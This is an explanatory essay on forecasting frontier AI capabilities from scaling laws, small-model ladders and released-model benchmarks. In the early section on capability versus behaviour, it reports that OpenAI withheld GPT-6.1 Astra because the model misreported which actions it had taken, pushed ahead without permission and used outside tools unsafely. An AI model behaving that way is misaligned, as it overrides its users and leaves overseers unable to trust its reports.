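# Are training runs still necessary for predicting what frontier AI models can do?

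## What a training run is and what it means to predict its result

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers produce such a model through training runs, which are planned periods of computation in which an optimisation procedure sets the model's internal numbers. They then test the model to find out what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone pays to train it. They disagree about how far these predictions can replace training runs or tests, partly because they use the same words to ask different questions.

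### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical weight that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start random, and training adjusts them. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights.

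Before training, teams collect text and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. During pretraining, the model receives the text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reported leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The result of pretraining is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

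Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. The reward can come from human preferences or from a check on whether a mathematical answer is correct. OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models (2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning these models write before answering. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

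Developers then freeze the weights, so praising or correcting the model in a chat does not change them. If Claude seems to remember someone, it is because software stored notes from earlier chats in a separate database that the model can read. Improvements after release come in batches, through further fine-tuning or better tools. This differs from online learning, in which the weights are updated continuously during use.

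Release also happens in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment comes last. A model has to pass a safety review to advance, so employees may be using it for real work well before its public release.

Anyone who predicts the result of a "training run" has to say which run they mean. A frontier model is the product of a pretraining run and usually one or more reinforcement-learning runs, and the same base model can go through several of the latter. For example, OpenAI trained and tested GPT-6.1 Astra, then scrapped its release in September 2026. The company hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz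 in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026).

### What there is to predict

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text that the developer kept out of training. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word gives the idea. Suppose someone types "see you" and then "tomorrow". If the keyboard had given "tomorrow" a probability of one half, its error on that word is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it had given one in ten, the error is about 2.30. The average over a long text of T tokens is the loss:

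L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(each token, given the tokens before it)

Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses measured on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a much later model. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the average uncertainty fell from a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens to a choice among 2.1. That sounds like a small change for several years of work, which suggests how hard it is to tell from a loss figure what a model can do. The figures also depend on the text and how software splits it into tokens, so losses from different developers are rarely directly comparable.

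Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a run uses, however many chips share them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. OLMo, one of the models studied in the paper, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be ten thousand times larger and, by Transformer's estimate, would take a standard laptop 30 million years. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate compute, model size and data to the loss a developer should expect.

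People outside a laboratory mostly care about how a model performs on downstream tasks, rather than about its loss. These are the tasks on which somebody scores the model after training, such as answering a multiple-choice question from a school science exam or fixing a bug in a program. A forecast of loss is useful to an employer or a government only if someone can translate it into scores on such tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this translation because it had proved so unreliable.

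A capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, while behaviour is what it does in a given situation. Knowing that a model can do something isn't enough to predict whether it will. OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken, that it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Even a perfect forecast of the model's coding scores would not have predicted these problems, because they don't reflect a lack of skill.

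An evaluation tests a trained model's capabilities or behaviour. Its result depends partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training used to draw out what the model can do. A badly prompted model may score poorly on a task it is capable of doing.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether training runs are still necessary may be asking whether a run is needed to create a capability. A forecast can't create one, but it is an open question how much new capability requires a new pretraining run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), draws a similar conclusion from Pachocki's figures, which show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and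 GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change of tokeniser may distort that comparison, and he adds that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Reinforcement learning is also training, so much of this evidence shows a shift from one kind of run to another. Only better tools and longer thinking at the time of use add capability without a run.

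Or the person may be asking whether the full-size run is needed to *know* what it will produce. An engineer can work out from the drawings what load a bridge will bear before it is built. OpenAI described a similar aim for GPT-4, writing in a passage quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. How good the forecast has to be depends on its use. A developer choosing between two designs may need only the expected loss, while a security team wants a much more specific forecast of whether the model will be able to break into a particular kind of system.

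The remaining question is whether anyone must test the finished model. A developer might trust a forecast enough to begin a run but not enough to release the product, just as engineers inspect bridges whose loads they have calculated. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were useful because they changed the company's decision, though an earlier forecast might have given the same warning. Testing also doesn't catch everything. In the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that unexpected capabilities may emerge during training and stay hidden until after deployment, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026).

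Someone can consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. For example, they might think that only a training run can create a capability, that small experiments can predict most of it, and that the finished model still needs testing.

### What could stand in for the full run

The most familiar substitute is to train smaller versions of the planned model, or train for a shorter time, and extend the trend. This uses much less compute, but it still requires training. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

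Forecasters can also plot the scores of released models against release date or compute and extrapolate the trend. This takes very little compute, so outsiders can do it. But it still depends on other people's training runs, because each data point is a finished model and there would be no new data if developers stopped training them.

With a good enough theory of deep learning, researchers could go further and use a network's design, data and optimisation procedure to calculate what it will learn, as engineers use mechanics to calculate the load on a beam. They would still train networks to check the theory, but in principle they wouldn't need a new run for each prediction.

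The last candidate is AI systems that do research themselves and reason much faster than people. They might find regularities in existing results that human researchers have missed, or develop the theory that humans lack. Pachocki reports that one of OpenAI's models began resolving open mathematical problems in quick succession, and he thinks similarly rapid advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027. He also acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiment than mathematics does, and AI systems that reason faster would still have to wait for the experiments they need. His forecast is also about finding better ways to train models, which is different from predicting what those methods will produce.

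### Why it matters to know in advance

The most obvious reason for a developer to predict a run's result is money. In early 2025 OpenAI would have needed around half its chips for three months to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", since the company needed the same chips to serve users and run experiments. Companies also commit to computing capacity years before they know what models it will give them. The Wall Street Journal found about $450 billion of cloud agreements in Anthropic's draft prospectus, mostly noncancelable and spread over seven to ten years, compared with the $7.3 billion the company spent on computing capacity in 2025. Mowshowitz quotes the Journal's report in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) but puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. These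 sums cover all of Anthropic's computing, including the service it sells to customers, and not just training runs, but they show how much money companies commit based on what they expect from future models.

Safety is another reason to predict a model's capabilities, because withholding a finished model that tests badly would not prevent any harm it causes during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, needs safeguards during development as well. Testing the finished model is too late to meet that second requirement, so someone has to estimate the capability during training or before it begins.

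Some of these early risks have already appeared. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the pretraining of a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of the weights, and that it warned investors such pauses could delay revenue. A stolen model is dangerous whether or not its developer meant to release it. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that four of its models had reached real outside systems during safety evaluations, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. Testing therefore carries its own risks, and the people who design a test need some idea beforehand of what they will be testing. It is unclear how much warning they can count on, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities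 and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

There are four main positions on these questions. Some people extrapolate, and think smaller runs and past models already provide enough information about the next model to base plans on. Others think a model's specific abilities and behaviours can be known only by testing it after it has been trained. Theorists, some of whom call their programme learning mechanics, think a mathematical account of how networks learn could eventually replace much of the trial and error. A fourth group expects large planned runs to become less important, as automated research and software changes improve models between runs and continuous learning means that models no longer have a finished version.

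## The case for extrapolation: predicting a planned run from smaller runs

Loss falls so regularly as models grow that a short formula describes it, which is the best evidence that small training runs can predict the result of a large one. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, but on several standard benchmarks researchers have predicted the large model's score to within about two percentage points, using around 1% of the large run's compute.

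### A formula for loss

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Researchers usually call this the Chinchilla paper, after the model that the team trained to test its conclusions. The team first trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then fitted their final losses to this formula:

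L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. The other five quantities are constants, which researchers estimate by finding the values that best reproduce the small models' losses.

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. Someone who writes "I had lunch with" could follow it with any of a hundred names, and no amount of training would enable a model to predict which one. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited text for a limited number of steps, and it shrinks as the developer adds tokens.

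The exponents α and β set how fast the extra loss shrinks. If α is 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides A/N^α by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, whether the model starts with a hundred million parameters or a hundred billion. This regularity makes extrapolation possible. The team observed the pattern and fitted it to data, but the fit doesn't explain why it holds.

Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The constants in the body of the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give:

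L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the same constants give:

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.09 ≈ 1.81

Since compute is roughly 6ND, the larger run would need 100 times as much, about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's average uncertainty would fall from the equivalent of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.1. A developer can do this calculation before buying any chips, and can try other values of N and D to see whether the same money would be better spent on a smaller model and more text.

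Hoffmann and colleagues used their small runs in this way. At the time, one of the largest language models was Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team's analysis implied that the same compute would produce a better model if used to train a network a quarter of the size on more than four times as much data. One of the three analyses behind this conclusion used no run larger than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/190 of Gopher's compute. When the team then trained Chinchilla to this specification, it beat Gopher on a wide range of downstream tasks, as the small runs had predicted.

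But small runs had also misled people. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The 2020 study lowered it on the same schedule in every run, whatever the run's length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Several developers followed the earlier advice and trained very large models on too little text.

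### The dispute over the constants

The Chinchilla constants were partly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They fitted the same formula to these points and got noticeably different constants. The last two columns show the losses the formula gives with each set of constants.

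| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in the paper's text | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Same fit, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

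Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The Chinchilla paper's text had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates B/D^β by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, because the original team had averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the paper's narrow margins of error, which the Epoch team calculated would have taken around 600,000 training runs to justify.

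The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself but differ more for the model ten times larger, where the original constants give a loss of 1.81 and the refit gives 1.89. The refit puts the floor, E, at about 1.82, so if it is right, no model of this kind could reach the 1.81 predicted by the original constants. The expected reduction in loss from a hundredfold increase in compute is 0.12 with the original constants and 0.09 with the refit.

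The refit changes the practical advice even more, because it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, while the original fit implies about 70. The Chinchilla team had followed its other two analyses, which also pointed to about 20, so the faulty fit didn't affect the model. But Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a plain-language summary of the work, acknowledges that many results built on the old constants may need revising, including some of Epoch's own. People had used the original fit so widely because it gives a loss for any combination of model size and data. That is useful to developers who train a small model for longer than is efficient because it is cheaper to serve to customers.

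I take this episode as evidence that the formula works but needs to be used carefully. The corrected fit describes the data well and agrees with the other two analyses. But two sets of constants can fit the small runs almost equally well and still give different predictions for the larger run being forecast.

*Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a modified version on several collections of training runs. On one full collection, the modified formula's error was about a third of the original's when extrapolating to larger models and less than half when extrapolating to more data, although the two had almost equal errors on the most distant targets. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, concludes that differences in how researchers set up and fit their experiments can significantly change their findings, and that no known method guarantees a good fit.

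### How accurate forecasts of loss are

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested how well such forecasts work in general. They collected the losses of 485 published models and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, each time leaving out the largest model in a family and predicting its loss from the others. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4%. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best of the small ones gave an average error of 18%.

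An error much below 4% may be impossible to reach reliably, because training is partly random. Each run starts from different random weights, and two otherwise identical runs can end with losses that differ by up to about 4%. A small model with unlucky starting weights can therefore skew the whole curve. This is why Choshen and colleagues sometimes got better forecasts from several small models than from one larger one. They also recommend using the losses developers record during a run, not only the final one.

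For the larger model in the worked example, a 4% error on a loss of 1.81 is about 0.07, more than half of the 0.12 improvement that the developer would be paying for. The developer could still correctly predict that the larger model will be better, but not precisely how much better. A developer with full control over its own runs may predict more accurately, since the 4% comes from public models that many different teams trained.

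Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think many forecasts are unreliable simply because researchers don't properly tune their small models' hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate. They found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Among models with 4 million parameters, about 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% among models with 134 million.

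They then fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable law. With 64 they could see one, but its forecasts were poor, and it became accurate only with 256. That is a lot of runs, but the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, and one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

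Even with careful tuning, extrapolation has limits. The team's laws worked across roughly a tenfold increase in model size. When they repeated the exercise with fresh samples of 128 runs at each size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor E. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing between two designs by extending both curves as far as possible and picking the lower one. Extrapolation saves a developer from training the wrong large model, but it has become expensive too, since they point out that experiments, rather than final training runs, now make up most of the cost of developing a model.

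### From loss to task scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by fitting a curve to smaller models, using 1,000 times less compute (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*).

OpenAI forecast the average *logarithm* of the pass rate. Suppose that three models of increasing size solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts, once in 100 and once in 10. On an ordinary chart, the smaller two would look like failures and the third like a sudden breakthrough, but on a logarithmic scale the three pass rates are evenly spaced, so a forecaster can extend the line. OpenAI also noted that a larger model could do worse on individual problems even while the average improved smoothly.

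Since then, researchers have developed two main ways to forecast scores on tasks. One predicts an intermediate quantity and then converts it into a score, while the other predicts the score directly from compute.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the two-step method to predict the scores of two models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. They built a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mixture. These came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the team trained each size on four different amounts of text.

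They then measured what they call task loss. One question in HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away. The correct ending is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". Task loss measures how low a probability the model gives to that text, adjusted for its length. It can fall steadily in small models that still answer the question incorrectly. The team fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task losses of the 16 models, separately for each benchmark, and used it to predict the task losses of the two large ones.

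The team then converted task loss into accuracy using an S-shaped curve, because a model with a very high task loss can only guess and a model with a very low one gets nearly everything right. They fitted the curve to about 1,400 points, which came from saving and testing copies of the small models throughout training. To predict a large model's accuracy, they put its predicted task loss into this curve.

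For the 13-billion-parameter model, they predicted 51.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and the model scored 51.6%. On HellaSwag they predicted 85.3% and it scored 83.2%. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they predicted 52.7% and it scored 63.8%. Across all eight benchmarks, the average error was 4.2 percentage points for this model and 3.8 for the smaller one. Training the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. The whole ladder used 1.3% as much compute as that model.

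The forecast for ARC-Challenge was too low because both steps erred in the same direction. The team predicted too high a task loss, and then too low an accuracy for that loss. A developer who relied on this forecast would have considerably underestimated the model, which is the worse kind of mistake for safety.

Bhagia and colleagues also chose conditions that made prediction easier. They left out two benchmarks on which the small models didn't improve steadily. They scored models by comparing the probabilities of the full answers rather than asking for a letter such as A or B, because models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. A ladder of smaller models therefore couldn't have shown that ability.

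Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. They propose a direct formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Here C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The constants A and α differ for each benchmark. If a model scores 0.50 on a benchmark, −ln Q is 0.69. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that figure, the formula gives a score of 0.71 after one increase and 0.84 after two. Scores start low, climb quickly and level off as they approach 1, as benchmark results usually do.

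The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. As a share of the actual score, the average error was 4.7% in one of the paper's tables and 2.0% in another, which compares methods. In that comparison, two versions of the two-step approach had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. The two-step versions often fitted the small models better but gave worse forecasts. The team thinks this is because errors from the first step grow in the second.

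I don't think this settles which method is better. Bhagia and colleagues also tried skipping the intermediate step, and found that two steps worked better on the benchmarks they cared about most, including MMLU. The two papers' error figures aren't comparable, because Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated about 200-fold and the Apple team less than sevenfold. The direct formula does have one practical advantage, which is that it works for tasks such as writing code, where there may be no single correct answer whose probability a researcher could measure.

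### Tasks where the model writes its own answer

Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, while people mostly use frontier models to write things. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied mathematics problems that a model has to solve by writing out an answer. They tested the public Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

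Their measure was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The team tried to predict pass-at-k from three things: training compute, model size together with the number of tokens, and the probability that a model gives to a correct solution somebody else has written. All three worked about equally well in predicting the largest model. Forecasts from compute became reliable for up to 100 attempts once the forecaster had models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the models had to be within about a factor of 30.

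The law based on written solutions kept nearly the same constants even when Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted it only to models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But to use the law before training the large model, a forecaster still has to predict what probability that model will give to those solutions.

### When the data or the design changes

All of these forecasts assume that the large model trains on the same mixture of data as the small ones. To link loss to capability, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as their pretraining data stay the same, even if they differ in size or architecture. Lourie's team checked this on a few tasks easy enough for tiny models, and results from two different architectures fell on a common line.

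If this holds more widely, a developer can compare two architectures without forecasting any task scores, because the design that reaches a given loss with less compute will also reach the matching capabilities with less compute. But to know what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do, someone still has to test a model with that loss or extrapolate from models with higher losses.

The correspondence between loss and capability breaks when the training data change. The Apple team repeated its experiments with C4, a collection of web text, in place of a mixture that included code and mathematics. The models still improved predictably on general questions, but their scores on code and mathematics were close to chance. A developer who plans to use a new mixture can train a new set of small models on it, as the ladder method already requires. Using small models to choose between mixtures is much harder,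 because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more capable model when the mixtures differ. Lourie and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limitation of their approach.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) partly address this problem in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger AI system) and record the model's predictions at each token. For example, they might measure how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, giving more weight to rare tokens. They combine these measurements into what they call proxy metrics. Small models that can't solve a problem may still differ in how well they predict the expert's solution.

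Patel and colleagues used models of 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training datasets by how well a billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. Their proxies were as accurate as rankings based on small models' actual task scores and used about 10,000 times less compute. In another test, the team ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the proxies scored 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. A low score for loss would be expected if loss tracks capability only among models trained on the same data. A ranking shows which option is best but not how good it will be. The team also made numerical forecasts by extending models' training curves to points with 18 times more compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

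Changes in design cause similar problems. To save effort, Choshen and colleagues took some constants for a new family of models from an older one. For the OLMo family, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from a 1-billion-parameter model. But for the OPT family, their forecast for a 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37% when they started from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, and by 15% when they started from one with 30 billion.

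In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks recorded during training. For a new run, the network takes the scores so far and the model's errors on individual tokens, and predicts the later scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, even though they gave the curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

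The network also handled unfamiliar models better. On families that differed in data, size and architecture from the ones used for fitting, the S-shaped curve's error was around four times higher than on familiar runs. The network's forecast ranges, meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, did so 77.6% of the time. But Hu and colleagues gave it data from the first 20% of each run before it predicted the rest. Its forecasts can therefore help a developer decide whether to stop a run that is going badly, or whether to strengthen security before the model becomes more capable, but not whether to start the run.

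Predictability also depends on how researchers score a task. Smooth measures such as average log pass rate are easier to extrapolate than a test that gives credit only when every step is right, but some tasks don't follow the trend however researchers score them. Krajewski and colleagues add that each task becomes predictable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. They fitted their formula only to models that scored at least 5 percentage points better than guessing. If none of the small models a developer can afford to train does better than guessing, the scores of those models can't be used to predict a larger model's score.

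These successes also come from models much smaller than today's. Apart from GPT-4, the largest model whose task scores these teams predicted from smaller ones used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2,500 times less than a run of 10^27 FLOP. The successes mostly concern pretraining, too. Bhagia and colleagues tested their target models before the last stage of pretraining, and the Apple team warns that later training can change a model's scores in ways its formula doesn't cover. A developer can use these methods to plan a base model with some confidence, but none of these teams forecast the result of the reinforcement learning that follows.

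## Forecasting the frontier from models already released

Anyone with a list of published test scores can forecast AI progress without training a model. The scores come from finished models, so they can include the effects of post-training, which forecasts from small pretraining runs leave out. But an outsider has no control over how developers made those models, and often doesn't know how much compute went into them. Some forecasters therefore use a model's scores on other tests instead of compute, and others use only its release date.

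### Using easy tests to predict hard ones

A scaling law normally needs several models trained by one developer in the same way at different sizes, but public model families often have only three to five. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a way to pool the families. It used the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

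Models that do well on one of the eight benchmarks usually do well on the others, so the team used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. The first sum, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding two more, which gave extra weight to reasoning and to programming, brought the total to about 97%.

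Within a family, each of these sums rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the capability measure and C is training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. A second formula, the same for every family, uses an S-shaped curve to convert S into a score on a harder task. This formula doesn't involve compute, so it works even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

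To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models that had used no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 that had used more. Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, "emergent" because small models scored near chance and large ones suddenly did well. With more models to fill the gap, the jump turned out to be a steep but smooth curve. The team could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where the rise would begin. The forecasts they published in May 2024 also held up well that September, when they checked them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

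The method also worked for agents, models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. The team fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of such tasks. Programming ability was especially important.

But to predict GPT-4's score as an agent, Ruan and colleagues needed its scores on the ordinary benchmarks, so somebody had to train and test GPT-4 first. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would have to estimate S from compute, using constants that are unknown for a new family until some of its models have been trained. The method can therefore save a lot of testing, but a developer can't learn much from it about a new design before the first training runs.

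### The best score for a given budget

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what score a developer could expect to reach with a given pretraining budget after good post-training. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations of public models and more than 2,000 new ones. Its estimate for each amount of compute is the score that 98% of models stay below.

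They didn't use the highest score because a single odd model can set it. For example, among the models built on Llama 3.2 1B, one with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best scored 36%. The team didn't investigate why, but training on the test questions could produce such a result.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to this upper edge, then checked whether the curve still held for models released in the next period. If it held, about 2% of the newer models would score above the curve.

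| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated upper edge at 10^24 FLOP | Did the edge hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Not in the earliest comparison |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |

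On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. Mathematics was different because better training methods kept raising the score developers could get from the same compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the upper edge of mathematics scores for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. A forecast based on the early curve would have badly underestimated mathematics, one of the skills developers were working hardest to improve.

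The stable results also come from an easier test than forecasting the next frontier model. The main comparisons looked only one period ahead, with later periods lasting three months. Zhang and colleagues also restricted them to amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolating. Their evaluations of newer models, which run to March 2026, suggest that the edge lasts longer than that on most tasks. But a developer planning a run larger than any in the data would have to extrapolate the curve, which the team didn't test.

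### Apollo Research's forecasts for 2026

Outsiders know when most frontier models were released, but not how much compute was used to train them. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to forecast how well the best agents would perform nearly a year later.

The method first predicted a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date by extending a straight-line trend. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The method then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

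The team compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. Predicting a model's chat rating from its date, and then its score from that rating, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Predicting scores directly gave an error of 12.5 points from date and 11.9 from compute. The most accurate method, with an error of 8.2 points, replaced the chat rating with Ruan and colleagues' first capability measure, but that requires benchmark results that aren't available for every frontier model.

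"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" makes two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. The lower forecast assumes a simple scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The higher one uses the best results on public leaderboards, where people had worked much harder to get the best performance out of the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

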